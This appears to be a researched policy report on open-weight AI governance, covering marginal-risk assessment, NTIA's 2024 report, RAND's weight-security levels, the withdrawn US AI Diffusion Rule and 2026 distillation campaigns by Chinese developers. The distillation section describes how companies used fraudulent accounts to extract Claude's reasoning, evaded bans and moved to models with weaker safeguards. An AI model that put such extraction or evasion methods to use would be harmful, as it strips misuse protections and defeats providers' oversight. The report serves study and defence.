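In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) called for evidence of marginal risk, the harm that releasing an open-weight model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. They argued that it is not enough to show that a model can do something harmful. A model may produce accurate information about a dangerous virus, for example, but so may a search engine. The 25 authors came mainly from universities and non-profit groups, but also included staff of Meta, Mozilla and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models.

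They proposed six steps for assessing it and worked through two cases. The table gives their assessment of one case, using AI to search software automatically for security flaws.

| Step | Assessment in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws they can exploit |
| Existing risk, without open-weight models | Already considerable. Automated search tools are old and some are free, and an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender must deal with all of them |
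| Existing defences | Several layers of protection, searches by the defenders themselves, and rewards for people who report flaws |
| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of malicious users automating the search with an open-weight model. A company hosting a closed model would also struggle to tell an attacker from a security tester |
| Ease of defending against the new risk | Fairly good. Models can extend the defenders' own search tools, and defenders have better access to the systems they protect |
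| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders will keep getting the best tools and will invest in using them, and better models will not upset the balance between attack and defence |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. In their other case, fake sexual images of real people, they found it considerable. Image-editing software had existed for decades, but open-weight models let people without skill make such images, which had already harmed people. Many of these models could run on a laptop, so it was too late to stop them from spreading. They favoured acting against models tailored to this purpose and against the websites that distribute the images.

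They also scored seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. The gaps did not make those studies wrong, but they helped to explain why experts talked past one another. One study might establish that a threat existed while another examined the defences, and each would draw a conclusion about the overall risk.

Kapoor and colleagues also credited open weights with protecting privacy and with several other benefits. Users can decide what a model should refuse, and scientists can repeat an experiment years later even if the provider has retired the model. The paper qualified these benefits too, noting that some research needs the training data, which most open-weight developers keep private, and that open weights do not make the chip market less concentrated.

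They acknowledged that their method cannot weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit, so a developer cannot use it alone to decide whether to publish, and that it does not cover dangers nobody has thought of. The choice of baseline is another difficulty. If ten models appear in turn, each slightly more dangerous than the last, each adds almost no risk compared with its predecessor, yet the tenth may be far more dangerous than anything available before the first. An assessor can avoid this by holding the baseline fixed, but then has to choose a date for it.

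The two papers conflict less than their reputations suggest. A person could accept the low rating for automated flaw-finding in 2024 and still agree that a much stronger model should stay closed, because the rating depends on the assumptions stated in the last row of the table. The papers disagree about who should bear the burden of proof while the evidence is missing. Seger and colleagues would place it on the developer, because a mistaken release is permanent. Kapoor and colleagues would place more of it on those who want restrictions, because a mistaken restriction also does damage and closed models are not automatically safe.

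### Washington decides to wait

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on the benefits and risks of "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The order defined dual-use foundation models as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make weapons. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, carried out the work and received 332 comments.

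NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) adopted marginal risk as its standard, with a stricter test. A risk counted only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies or smaller models, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. NTIA added that one unsafe open-weight model did not justify publishing another.

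In *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NTIA weighed three options. One was to restrict weights through outright bans, export controls, licences or compulsory staged release. This might keep dangerous models from terrorists and rival states, but it would also slow safety research, could drive developers abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters thought restrictions would violate the First Amendment, a question the encryption cases had left open.

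A second option was to accept or promote openness, for example with subsidies. That would burden developers least, but the government would learn little about the risks as they developed. The third was to monitor the models and build the ability to act, at some cost to taxpayers and to the companies required to disclose information.

NTIA chose monitoring after finding too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government choose indicators for each risk, set a threshold for each, and consider intervening once a threshold was crossed and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits. It said that limits on weights would need "significant evidence of risk" and that other measures, such as controls on laboratory materials, might work better.

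An appendix shows how this might work for weapons, using two indicators, which are how much training a person needs to build a weapon with a model's help and how easily that person can get the materials. If the job takes a specialised doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the government does nothing. If someone with a master's degree could do it with materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restriction, officials should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If an average person could do it even with heavily regulated materials, the only option listed is to restrict the models. NTIA offered these examples as an illustration and left the real thresholds to experts.

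NTIA itself pointed out that, under this plan, evidence that a model is dangerous may arrive only after someone has published it, when restrictions can no longer remove the capability. It therefore proposed watching closed models, since their abilities tend to reach open-weight models within months or years. It called this lag the "policymaking runway". Two years would be long enough for officials to test a closed model, consult and write a rule before an open-weight equivalent appeared, but with a lag of a few months, as in 2026, they would need to have the rule ready in advance. NTIA also admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks.

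Defining models by size was also a problem. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, fell below the order's size limit but beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests, so a monitor who counted parameters would have overlooked it.

### Access policies written by companies

While the government waited, developers still made the decisions about access. The leading companies had published safety frameworks, which set out the tests and precautions they would apply as their models grew more capable. But Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, found that these frameworks contained little about who should get what kind of access. OpenAI, for example, mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties but didn't explain how a party could earn that trust.

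Kembery and Reed proposed that each company publish a "responsible access policy". The company would test a model separately for each kind of access, because a model that is safe in a chat window may be less safe when users can retrain it. It would also assess the skill, time and resources of each group of users, and commit in advance to conditions for widening or withdrawing access. When the evidence was unclear, it could first run the model for a sustained period on a closely watched server.

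They suggested showing the results in a matrix of user groups against kinds of access. The sample below uses their groups for an imaginary model that is very good at finding flaws in software. "Yes" means there is strong evidence that access would be safe and beneficial, "unclear" means the company needs more research, and "no" means the risks may outweigh the benefits.

| User group | Chat | Programming interface | Fine-tuning on the company's servers | Download of the weights |
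|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and their AI safety institutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Trusted auditors and partners | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Research community | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| General public | Yes | Unclear | No | No |

Suppose a university group asks to fine-tune this model. The company could admit a few researchers, watch what they do for three months, and then change the entry to "yes" or "no". It could later reverse this or any other decision in the first three columns, but it could not undo a download, so a "yes" in the last column needs stronger evidence. Downloaded weights can also spread from the group in one row to those in others, as the LLaMA leak showed.

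A matrix like this would make a company's reasoning visible and give customers some warning of changes, but the reasoning would not become impartial, because the company would fill in the cells and profit from many of the "yes" entries. Kembery and Reed acknowledged this conflict of interest, and warned that badly executed policies might weaken support for legislation without making access any safer. Kembery and colleagues wanted governments to test different kinds of access themselves and, after about 18 months, to consider making good practice compulsory. They also wanted international agreement on good practice.

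### Protecting weights from theft

Withholding weights does little to control access if someone can steal them. In May 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues. The report identified 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five security levels, based on which attackers a developer could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
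|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's amateur attacker has a few days and about $1,000, while the attacker at level 5 has years, around 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. RAND recommended several early measures, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer employees access to them and guarding against disloyal staff. It judged that no company could yet achieve level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

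Most public information about the security levels that developers have reached comes from the developers themselves. Google DeepMind tied its safety framework to RAND's scale in February 2025. The framework recommended level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. These were targets, and the framework did not certify that the company had met them.

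Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had tightened security for its Claude Opus 4 model. Its standard covered criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but excluded sophisticated insiders and states that specifically targeted the company. By that description, the standard fell short of RAND's level 3 on insiders and well short of level 4. Such a developer can keep its weights from the people who shared LLaMA on 4chan but cannot promise to keep them from a determined foreign intelligence service.

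## The US AI Diffusion Rule, January to May 2025

RAND's security levels were only advice, but on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department wrote similar security conditions into export law as part of a much larger plan for distributing AI around the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, limited sales of advanced chips to most countries. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, it would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, two days before companies had to comply. The rule remains the most detailed scheme a government has written for deciding who may hold frontier models.

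BIS planned to keep the biggest chip clusters and the most advanced model weights in places it trusted, while people elsewhere used the models over the internet. The rule put no new restrictions on apps or APIs.

### Three groups of countries

| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of covered models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The United States and 18 allies | Mostly free of licences, once the buyer signs a certificate | Free of licences |
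| Middle | Most of the world | Limited quantities | BIS would normally refuse, unless the holder has its headquarters in a trusted country |
| Restricted | China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others under a US arms embargo | BIS would normally refuse, as before | BIS would normally refuse |

The 18 allies were 12 European countries (the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland) plus Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose places whose governments had acted to stop advanced technology from being passed on, and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served common interests. The location of a company's headquarters also mattered, so the German subsidiary of a Chinese firm counted as Chinese.

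Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) pointed out that the middle group mixed close partners, such as Israel, Singapore and several NATO members, with countries that US officials usually regard as likely smuggling routes. The rule also divided the European Union, placing ten of its 27 members in the trusted group, 16 in the middle one and Cyprus on the restricted list.

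### Limits on chips

BIS measured chips by "total processing performance", a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of the period, scores about 15,800, and the approximate H100 equivalents in this table are based on that score.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit | In H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Any one buyer outside the restricted group | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
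| Ordinary licences | All buyers in one middle-group country together | 790 million in total for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| National validated user | One approved company in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal validated user | An approved company with headquarters in a trusted country | Shares of the company's own computing power | No fixed number |

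Every country in the middle group started with the same allowance, so Malta could buy as many chips as India. BIS could double a country's allowance if the country's government gave security assurances. Once a country had used its allowance, BIS would refuse further licences.

Companies could get around these limits by being approved as validated users, and a national validated user's chips did not count against its country's total. BIS set the company limits so that companies could build clusters about a year behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need. A universal validated user could build data centres almost anywhere outside the restricted group with a single approval, but could put no more than 25% of its computing power outside the trusted countries and no more than 7% in any one country there. An American company with this status also had to keep at least half of its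 computing power in the United States. Gibson Dunn found no precedent in US export regulations for telling companies where to keep their computing power.

BIS started counting chips towards the allowances on 13 January 2025. The rule gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of its requirements, and until 15 January 2026 to meet the main security standards.

### Security conditions

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the amendments that set the conditions for validated users. An applicant had to be free of ties to the military and intelligence services of restricted countries, and to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based there. It had to report its stock of chips every six months. Its data centres had to meet one of the US government's strictest standards for cloud computing, and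 an outside assessor had to check them every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an alarm system with a 15-minute response time.

The conditions for weights were more specific. A company had to store them on machines that held no other organisation's data and limit how fast information could leave through each connection to those machines. If a connection was fast enough to copy the whole model within six months, the company could offer only a narrow programming interface over it. For a one-terabyte model, this restriction applied to any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slow even for a home internet line.

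These conditions applied to weights sent abroad. A developer that kept its weights in the United States and never applied for validated status had no new duty to protect them, although thieves could steal them there too.

### The controls on weights

The rule's control-list entry for model weights, 4E091, covered models trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations. Sending such weights to any country required a licence. BIS waived the licence for companies located and headquartered in trusted countries. Those companies could also keep weights at their sites in the middle group of countries if the sites met the security standards. Anyone else had to apply for a licence, which BIS would probably refuse. BIS also relaxed the deemed-export rule for permanent employees of companies from trusted countries, so an Indian engineer at a San Francisco laboratory could work with the weights without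 a licence.

Portugal, where the translation firm is based, was in the middle group. An American developer could sell the firm access to a model through a chat service or programming interface without a licence. It could also store the model in its own secure data centre in Lisbon. But it could not send the firm the model's weights unless BIS made an exception. If the developer posted the weights on a public website, anyone in Lisbon or Beijing could download them, because 4E091 did not cover published weights.

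The exemption for open weights was the opposite of the 1990s policy on encryption software, which stayed under control even after it was published. BIS said it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open-weight models less capable than the best closed ones. It also concluded, citing NTIA's 2024 report, that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objected that BIS had set out to control weights and then exempted most of them. BIS intended to control only frontier models, but the exemption let developers lawfully avoid licensing by publishing their weights, which was worse for security.

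People who retrained a published model were exempt as well, up to a point. The entry covered the new version only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.)

The rule would also have exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since there is little reason to steal a model worse than one available for free. As National Law Review explains, this would have let the threshold rise as better open-weight models appeared. For example, if matching the best open-weight model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would not need a licence.

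But the entry measured a model's weakness by its training operations rather than its performance. Suppose someone published an excellent model that the most efficient published methods could match with 5 × 10^25 operations. The threshold would stay at 10^26, and a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would still need a licence even if it performed no better than the published one. The exemption would therefore have worked badly when open-weight models were efficient, and those were the models most likely to make the control pointless.

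BIS also claimed authority over closed models trained abroad. If a foreign developer trained a model on advanced chips subject to US export rules, the model's weights became subject to those rules too. Gibson Dunn thought few advanced closed models would escape this provision, because almost all leading chips depend on American technology. The firm doubted that BIS could enforce the claim, or that foreign developers would accept it or even learn of it.

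### Calculating the threshold

The usual estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The entry itself derives the factor of 6. For each token, producing an answer takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the model to correct its errors takes another four. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many recent ones do, the formula counts only the parameters used.

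Take a model with one trillion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25

This is 10% below the threshold, so the developer could send the weights to Lisbon without a licence under 4E091. Training on 17 trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^26, and BIS would normally refuse a licence. The two models would probably be hard to tell apart in use.

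A more serious problem is that the threshold counts training operations, and the same number of operations keeps producing more capable models. At the low end of Barnett's range, efficiency triples each year, so after two years a developer could match the model above with 10^25 operations. Or it could use 9 × 10^25 again, still without needing a licence, and get a model that would have taken about 8 × 10^26 operations with the earlier methods, eight times the threshold. The count also leaves out any improvement from letting a finished model work longer on each answer.

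BIS called training operations a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures. Updating the threshold alone could not have solved the problem, because BIS's two aims required opposite changes. BIS would have had to lower the threshold every year, as training became more efficient, to keep a particular dangerous ability under control. But to control only the frontier, it would have had to raise the threshold as leading developers used more computing, as Gibson Dunn expected it to do.

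The entry did address one way to keep the count low, which is to train a smaller model on a larger one's output. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it too. Suppose the trillion-parameter model above writes three trillion tokens, and another developer uses them to train a smaller model with 2 × 10^25 operations.

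| Part of the calculation | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the smaller model | 2 × 10^25 |
| Generating the data, at two operations per parameter per token | 0.6 × 10^25 |
| Training the model that generated it | 9 × 10^25 |
| Total | 11.6 × 10^25 |

The smaller model would exceed the threshold, although its own training used only a fifth of the permitted amount. To apply this provision, BIS would have needed to know where a developer's training data came from, and a developer who had copied another company's model would have had a strong reason to hide it.

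### Arguments for and against the rule

BIS mainly argued that a single theft of a model's weights could permanently give its full abilities to a group such as a terrorist organization. Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips they could not import directly, so BIS did not think a ban on sales to China was enough. It also wanted time to study each generation of models before the weights spread.

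The limits on chips gave foreign companies a reason to improve their security, because by 2027 a single approved company could have had more than six times its whole country's ordinary allowance. Gibson Dunn thought the conditions would also draw middle-group countries towards American technology, and that the rule would make it harder for Chinese developers to rent chips abroad.

The European Commission objected on the day BIS announced the rule. Two of its senior members, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said the rule should not restrict some EU countries' access to chips, and that selling to Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk. Ned Finkle, a vice-president of Nvidia, complained that the government had drafted the rule in secret and would control how American companies marketed their products. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, warned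 in February that customers in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not be sure of getting enough American chips.

Nvidia and Microsoft stood to lose sales, but their complaints had some merit. BIS expected about 800 extra filings, and its cost estimate covered little more than that paperwork. It left out the cost of the guards, audits and rebuilt supply chains that validated users would need.

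In the short run, Smith's warning about Chinese suppliers was stronger for models than for chips. A company in the middle group could download a Chinese open-weight model immediately. But in June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Trump administration's head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all for customers in China.

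### Withdrawal

In January, Gibson Dunn expected much of the rule to survive, because the new administration also wanted to protect America's technological lead. But on 13 May 2025, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Steptoe, the department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Kessler told officials not to enforce it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* notes that BIS said it would publish a formal notice and a replacement rule, but gave no timetable and did not describe the replacement.

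The instruction to officials did not remove the regulation. eCFR's *§ 740.27 License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows that on 7 August 2026 the regulations still contained the licence exception for weights, which refers to 4E091 by number. The formal repeal that Gayed reported must have taken effect after that. For more than 14 months, therefore, a company that sent covered weights to Lisbon without a licence would have violated the regulations as written, with only BIS's word that it would not be punished. During that period, Commerce separately restricted frontier models through its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

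### Deals and export promotion

Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that BIS published with the May announcement. They covered the use of American chips to train AI models, ways to prevent buyers from passing chips on, and the risks of dealing in advanced Chinese chips. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* concluded that companies would have to check their customers more carefully but could work more freely with countries that the rule would have restricted.

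The administration then negotiated with individual countries and companies. President Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in the week of the withdrawal and announced large AI projects there. In November 2025 Commerce authorised Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, and G42, based in Abu Dhabi, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. Under the Diffusion Rule, G42 could have looked up its limit for every quarter until 2027. Its limit now depended on an intergovernmental agreement with mostly private terms. Such an agreement can suit one buyer better than a uniform allowance, but other buyers cannot tell what they would have to do to get the same treatment.

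Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 for a different purpose, to increase foreign sales. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and the government supports those it selects with financing and diplomacy. In a notice in the Federal Register (2025), Commerce asked for public comments on the programme's design by 28 November. The Biden administration had rationed chips to middle-group countries and offered them American models mainly as a hosted service, while the new programme offers to help them buy both chips and models.

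## Copying models through their answers, 2025 and 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule put no new limits on hosted access to models. During 2026, American developers reported that Chinese companies were exploiting this access on a huge scale for distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Distillation had long been routine engineering, but it now became a matter for security agencies and Congress.

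### How one model learns from another

Suppose a company wants a small model that can translate contracts. It sends 100,000 clauses to a stronger hosted model, the teacher, saves the translations, and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar ones. The company needs only an account, because the student can learn much of what it needs from the teacher's answers. Developers often use this method, called distillation, to make cheaper versions of their own large models, and some, including OpenAI, offer customers tools for it.

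"Distillation" once had a narrower meaning, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 Interconnects essay by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI. In the original method, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to its possible outputs. Hosted models do not fully reveal these probabilities, and today's distillers use the teacher's answers as training data.

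*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes other uses of a teacher model. The teacher can write out its reasoning step by step, remove errors from training data the developer already has, or grade the student's attempts at a problem. Grading is most useful on long tasks because ordinary software can't check them the way it can check a sum. Only a very capable model can judge whether a student has correctly rewritten a large program in another programming language.

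A model's reasoning is especially valuable to copy. Anthropic compared student models trained on the full reasoning of its Claude Opus 4.8 model with others trained on summaries of it, according to the Chinese journalist 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic reports progress against distillation"). Those trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and those trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The 8.6-point difference shows what full reasoning adds over summaries, but measuring everything a student learned from Claude would also require its score without any of Claude's data.

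Lambert notes that training on a teacher model's answers sometimes makes the student worse, and that finding out why takes research. Distillation also helps less with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and learns from its successes, because the student has to make those attempts itself and they use most of the computing power.

Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that Claude's general reasoning carries over to a distilled model but its protections against misuse do not. The distilled model may therefore become more useful for biological or computer attacks even if few of the copied answers concerned those subjects.

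### The accusations

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI accused the company of training on reasoning that OpenAI kept hidden from users. In February 2026 OpenAI complained to US lawmakers about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026).

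Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The company's September report named seven. The table counts exchanges, each a request and Claude's reply.

| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July 2026 |
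| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count; it bought transcripts from data sellers |

Anthropic had also written to two senators in June about Alibaba. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The period overlaps with the one in the table, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another think tank, cautions that nobody has independently verified the counts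 in Anthropic's February and June disclosures.

Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its replies as their own models'. One request, from a user who Anthropic thought was probably linked to the Chinese army, contained surveillance-camera data about a person in Chengdu. Another exposed working login details for a Russian government database. These customers probably did not know their requests were going to an American company. Shevlane's 2022 proposal for structured access left privacy largely unaddressed, and these requests illustrate some of what a provider can see.

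On 9 September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA also accused Chinese AI companies of distillation. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun. The agencies called distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

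The agencies give some dates that do not fit together. They say that DeepSeek trained R1 and another model, V3, on data it had taken from American models by mid-2025. But their list of those models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had first released R1 and V3 months earlier, although it later updated both.

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. The Chinese government called the accusations baseless and American threats of sanctions "technological bullying", according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). In September the government warned of countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

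A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributed the American campaign to unease about China's progress, especially its open models. But CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a Fudan researcher, as saying that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts".

### The developers' defences

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. When it detects signs of unauthorised resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require users to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. It has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. New accounts often replace the closed ones, so Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against the whole group.

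In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) described stronger measures. They restrict access to Claude's reasoning, block attempts to extract it and make repeated attempts more expensive. Early evidence suggested that distillers were collecting 90 to 99% less data. It will take longer to see whether this makes their models worse.

Measures against distillation also burden honest customers. Some have to update their software, and Anthropic charges for requests it blocks. It puts the rate of mistaken blocks below 0.1%, which could still mean hundreds of mistakes in every million legitimate requests. Distillers are also paying customers, and 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning them away. Developers that need the revenue more have a reason to do less to stop distillation.

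Strong defences at one company can shift copying to another company's models. Anthropic saw Zhipu give up on copying Claude Fable 5's hacking abilities and switch to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because Zhipu's staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. Developers therefore benefit from warning one another, and have begun to do so through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

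CNAS found two legal obstacles to this. Companies worry that cooperating with competitors could break antitrust law, and they are unsure how much customer information the Stored Communications Act lets them disclose. CNAS proposed official guidance on both points and suggested that companies exchange coded fingerprints of suspicious prompts instead of the prompts themselves.

The US agencies also advised developers to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, to make them less useful as training data. This is harder to defend than blocking, because a customer suspected by mistake would know they had been blocked and could complain, but may never notice slightly worse answers.

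### The April memo and proposed penalties

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memo known as NSTM-4. Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) described it as the first major US government response. In it, Kratsios promised that the government would share information with American developers, help them strengthen their defences and look for ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. The Next Web reported that the memo was a policy statement and imposed no sanctions.

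Kratsios made a more limited claim than the agencies did in September. The memo said that distilled models appear to perform comparably "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. The memo also said that these models do not reproduce the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

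A day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess distillation campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that the United States could impose sanctions over the alleged theft.

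Export law offered a weaker penalty. The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on its Entity List, after which exporters need a licence to send it controlled items. But CNAS pointed out in June that BIS did not count a model's answers sent over the internet as controlled items, a position that was disputed that same month. An American developer might therefore still be able to serve a listed company lawfully.

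CNAS wanted the President to declare a national emergency, which would give the government power to forbid such service. It proposed starting with financial sanctions on the resellers and a ban on providing AI services to the Chinese developers. If the developers continued, the government would extend the financial sanctions to them.

Others wanted tighter controls on chips. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* criticised the April memo for leaving out the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because doing it at scale requires advanced chips. Lambert expected limits on chip sales to achieve far more than limits on distillation, which seemed almost impossible to enforce fully.

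### How much distillation explains

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, noted in May 2026 that estimates of distillation's importance differ widely and rarely come with numbers. Anthropic has since published much larger counts of exchanges and its test with Opus 4.8, but neither measures what a Chinese company gained. CNAS explains that measuring the gain directly would mean training the same model twice, once with the copied data and once without. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders do not have.

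Lambert assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which puts the February total at roughly 150 to 400 billion. By comparison, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 model used 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns to imitate good answers.

CNAS also compares the copied data with the estimated 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek's R1 used at that stage. It says that even if the three companies had divided the copied data equally, each share would exceed R1's total "by orders of magnitude", but each would be about 8 to 21 times as large. DeepSeek's actual share was only 150,000 exchanges, or between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than R1 used.

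Lambert thought so few exchanges would make a negligible difference to DeepSeek's next model, and concluded that distillation was not crucial to the Chinese developers' progress. The September figures weaken his argument about volume. DeepSeek made 80 times its February count of exchanges in two weeks of July, and on Lambert's assumption Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. But not all of the developers' exchanges became new training material. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already copied, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own development tools.

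Test scores are also ambiguous evidence. SCSP reproduces an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 tests. On that index, the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and 3 points behind in January 2025, when R1 appeared. By November 2025 the gap had widened to about 9 points, although the US agencies say distillation continued throughout that year. American developers may have sped up. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers made real advances, but says test scores cannot be used to separate those from the effects of distillation.

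Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled Claude Fable 5 on important tests. The US agencies say that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. But Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July, so the data probably affected only the last stages of training. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told DW that much of Kimi K3's success came from talent, infrastructure and resources.

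Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers time and computing, especially in coding and in tasks where a model uses other software, since their requests often targeted both. It does not explain their ability to build large models and run reinforcement learning on them. Stopping it would probably slow these companies, but they could still train strong models.

### Two standards for copying

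In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) accuses the US government of inconsistency. On 1 September the Justice Department supported OpenAI in its copyright dispute with the *New York Times* and other publishers. The department argued that training a model on copyrighted text is fair use, which US law allows without the owner's permission. It added that requiring licences for everything would give foreign rivals an advantage. Eight days later, the security agencies condemned Chinese companies for training on American models' answers.

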